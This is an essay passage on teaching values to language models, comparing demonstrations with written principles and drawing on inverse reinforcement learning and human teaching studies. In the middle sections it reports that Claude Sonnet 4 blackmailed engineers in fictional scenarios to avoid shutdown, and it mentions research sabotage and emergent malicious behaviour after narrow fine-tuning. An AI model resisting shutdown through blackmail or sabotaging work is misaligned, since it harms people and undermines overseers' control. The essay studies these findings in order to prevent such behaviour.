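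- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they did, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

A short program can construct each of these three explanations from the behavior itself. Every correct explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much simpler than the behavior, and these three are close to that minimum. A sensible explanation also has to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favor the absurd explanations over the sensible one.

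Even without these three, every sensible explanation has a counterpart with the opposite rewards and a reversed planner. A doctor who tells patients the truth may value honesty and act on it well, or may value deception and fail at it every time. Switching from one explanation to the other takes two minus signs, which barely change the length of the program. Both predict the same behavior in every environment, so varying the environment, which solved Amin and Singh's problem, doesn't help here.

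The argument has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, and a difference of just 10 bits would make one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as another under the standard simplicity prior. That difference would not necessarily favor the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible explanations are more complex, and they support this with examples.

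They think inferring values is still possible, since people do it all day and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that observation and simplicity alone can't supply these assumptions.

### What a pretrained model brings with it

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, a base model given demonstrations has already been trained on novels, court reports and advice columns in which people explain one another's motives. Hardly anyone in them explains honesty as failed deception, so pretraining probably gives the model something close to the assumptions that people share. What people write about motives is also behavior, so taking it at face value is itself a normative assumption, but training a model to predict human text builds that assumption in without anyone having to state it.

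Fine-tuning experiments provide evidence that models have such a prior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and asked them open-ended questions unrelated to the training. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were harmful or malicious, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. The examples could be explained narrowly by a writer who gives bad medical advice, but the models often behaved as if the writer were malicious in general.

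Inside the models, this training strengthened patterns of activity associated with deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening one such pattern in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, while strengthening randomly chosen patterns had almost no effect. Web pages that activated the influential patterns tended to feature villains and domination. This suggests that the models group bad traits into characters, as the Bayesian account of the plateau assumes they do with an assistant's habits. The experiment changed the models' weights, but Vetter and colleagues also cite work by Afonin and colleagues (2026) in which narrow examples in a prompt had a similar effect.

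The prior can also fill gaps badly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in these scenarios it acted on its own with software tools. The researchers think it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of whom come from science fiction. In a related scenario about research sabotage, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

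Recovering a unique set of values may also be unnecessary. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that learns from an expert's behavior and performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, although it may never identify those standards. For a narrow job like gardening advice, the two assistants in the table would be equally good.

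The reassurance is weaker when the assistant faces situations unlike those in the demonstrations. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward function that merely reproduces an agent's behavior is enough to imitate the agent in the same environment, but predicting its behavior in a different one may require knowing its actual rewards. People mostly want to give an assistant values rather than a list of responses because they expect it to meet situations that nobody demonstrated.

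### Showing people and telling them

Writing "safety comes before honesty" in the prompt could avoid much of this. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) measured when telling people a rule works better than showing them in *Show or tell?*. Participants played a computer game in pairs, with colored shapes each worth plus or minus one point. Only the teacher could see the values, and only the learner could collect the shapes.

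The shapes came in eight kinds, which differed in color, outline and whether they were filled. A shape's value depended on one feature in the easiest version and on combinations of features in the harder ones. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent a written message and others replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, learners had to give the value of each kind.

In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, learners who received written messages did better overall than those who watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. In the fitted statistical model, messages multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rule, 2.3 for the intermediate one and 3.6 for the hardest. There was also weak evidence (p = 0.045) that learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For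 example, someone who saw a teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that triangles were good and everything else was bad.

The second experiment, with 284 pairs, showed that messages work when the teacher and learner both have words for the features that matter. Some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their shapes or colors. They had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Demonstrations were as effective as before, because most teachers collected as many points as they could.

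Other studies also find that demonstration and language have different strengths. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier study with a similar name, concludes that demonstration is robust but unspecific, while language is more precise. Many of its teachers described the most valuable objects immediately but took much longer to mention that other objects were worthless, if at all. *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023) describes experiments by Moskvichev and colleagues in which explanations and examples worked equally well when teachers could provide unlimited material. Explanations were more reliable when material was limited, and both together worked best. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), artificial agents taught one another easy tasks better by demonstration and hard ones better by language.

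A general assistant's values resemble the hard rules in these experiments because the right response depends on combinations of features. A language model might plausibly share the demonstration learner's preference for simple rules and learn "decline when the user is angry" from the neighbor's address example. Unlike honesty, though, the rules in these experiments could be stated correctly in a short message.

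### Training on reasons as well as actions

For AI systems, the closest comparison between showing and explaining comes from training, not prompting. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The rate of misbehavior across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

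The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values. They removed the instructions before training the model on the responses. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The assistant resisted the temptation in both the old and new examples, but the new ones also included its reasons.

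Training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios. In the advice conversations, a user asks about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a considered answer, but the assistant never faces a temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

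The subject matter of the dilemmas can't explain this success. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely below the initial 22%. Written principles therefore helped produce the examples, even though the model never saw the principles during this training. But the rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

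Training can also teach principles directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, none of which were demonstrations of an assistant answering a user. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Their overall impression is that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar method, "model spec midtraining", which trains on synthetic documents that describe a model following its specification. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of that method as helping models generalize from one principle in the specification to the rest.

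These results apply only indirectly to prompts, because a prompt of 20 demonstrations must rely on what the model already knows. Still, 10,000 correct actions had little effect without reasons, which suggests that the number of examples was not the limit.

### What written principles leave open

Written principles have the reverse problem, because a short phrase can cover very different behavior. "Be kind" might mean softening criticism or refusing to soften it. Liu and colleagues studied this problem using 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution. They chose these from a list of 211 by removing duplicates and keeping only values that were concrete, had a clear opposite and could be tested in a single conversation.

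One study fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to follow one value at a time, then measured whether they followed other values more or less often. It tested them on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. For example, if a model sided with fairness in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on candor and 70% afterward, that training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%.

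The researchers then tried to predict these side effects. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely correlated with them (0.05). The similarity between a model's internal states when it applied the two values had a correlation of 0.45, where the highest achievable was about 0.89. Comparing the text of example responses instead of the descriptions also improved the predictions substantially.

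The finding shows that an author can't tell from the wording of two principles whether teaching one will strengthen or weaken the other. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, which few people would have predicted from a definition of empathy. The finding doesn't show that models can't understand descriptions of values, because a separate, much smaller model, rather than the trained models, judged how similar the descriptions were.

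Examples help fix what the words in a principle mean. A prompt that says "be kind" and includes an example of honest but gentle criticism of a poem rules out reading kindness as praise. Without examples, a base model may not respond much to principles, and even with examples, URIAL's written rules mattered mainly for safety.

Which principles a prompt includes also matters. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tried to make a model's advice reflect each user's priorities among 19 values, such as security and achievement. Telling the model about the two values most relevant to both the request and the user worked better than giving it the user's entire profile. A long statement of principles may therefore weaken the effect of the ones that apply. An example can indicate which principle applies by showing a situation where it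 does.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about its constitution might learn to recite them without acting on them. This is less of a risk with demonstrations, because they train the model on the action itself.

### Choosing examples

Demonstrations meant to convey values should include conflicts between values. This follows from theory, as the hotel case illustrates. The training experiments offer some support, since conversations about dilemmas were so efficient, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare them with equally well-written conversations without dilemmas.

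Ordinary conversations won't supply the right conflicts by chance, so anyone who wants examples of safety conflicting with honesty has to write them deliberately. In a sample of 10,000 real requests to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. But their own scenarios covered 132 pairs of values, and if real tensions were spread evenly over those pairs, each pair would come up in about 1 in 530 advice requests.

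Contrasting cases are useful for a similar reason. The hotel demonstration fits an assistant that protects people from violence, but also one that always denies a guest is staying there, no matter who asks. In a second demonstration, a guest has asked the hotel to send up her sister, and the assistant tells the sister the room number. This rules out the assistant that always denies it. The two requests should be as similar as possible apart from the feature that changes the response, so that the model can't learn to respond to some other difference instead.

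This advice also follows from theory, and none of the prompting experiments tested it on values. Following it could lead to the inconsistency that Han observed when demonstrations mixed refusals with compliance. Stating the reason in each reply might prevent this, since "I can't tell you, because you've threatened her" shows which feature matters. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments support including reasons in training examples, but not specifically in contrasting pairs or in prompts.

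Variety has more direct support than either of the other two. In Amin and Singh's simulations, no amount of observation in one maze could make up for seeing others. For language models, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to some of Anthropic's safety training and varied the instructions at the start of each conversation. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Misbehavior in the blackmail-type tests still fell substantially, presumably because the examples of good behavior were no longer all plain chats.

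The kind of variety matters, though. Zhao and colleagues' demonstrations covered many skills and topics, yet improvement in assistant behavior still leveled off early. Those demonstrations were not designed around conflicts between values. Twenty demonstrations on twenty topics may contain only one or two facts about how the assistant would trade one value against another.

People seem to make similar choices when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, participants moved through a grid of colored tiles, either doing the task or showing someone else how to do it. Those who were teaching visited a wider range of safe tiles and spent more of their visits on the colored ones, which the learner was uncertain about (87%, compared with 82%). They also retraced their steps more often, as a signal. Unlike the agents observed in inverse reinforcement learning, an author who writes demonstrations for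 a model can deliberately make them informative.

An experimenter could test this advice directly in prompts with fairly little effort. They could fix the number of demonstrations at 20, replace some ordinary ones with conflicts or contrasting pairs, and add a sentence of reasoning to the replies in half of the prompts. The test questions would have to include conflicts that no demonstration covers, since MT-Bench and AlpacaEval might easily fail to show the difference.
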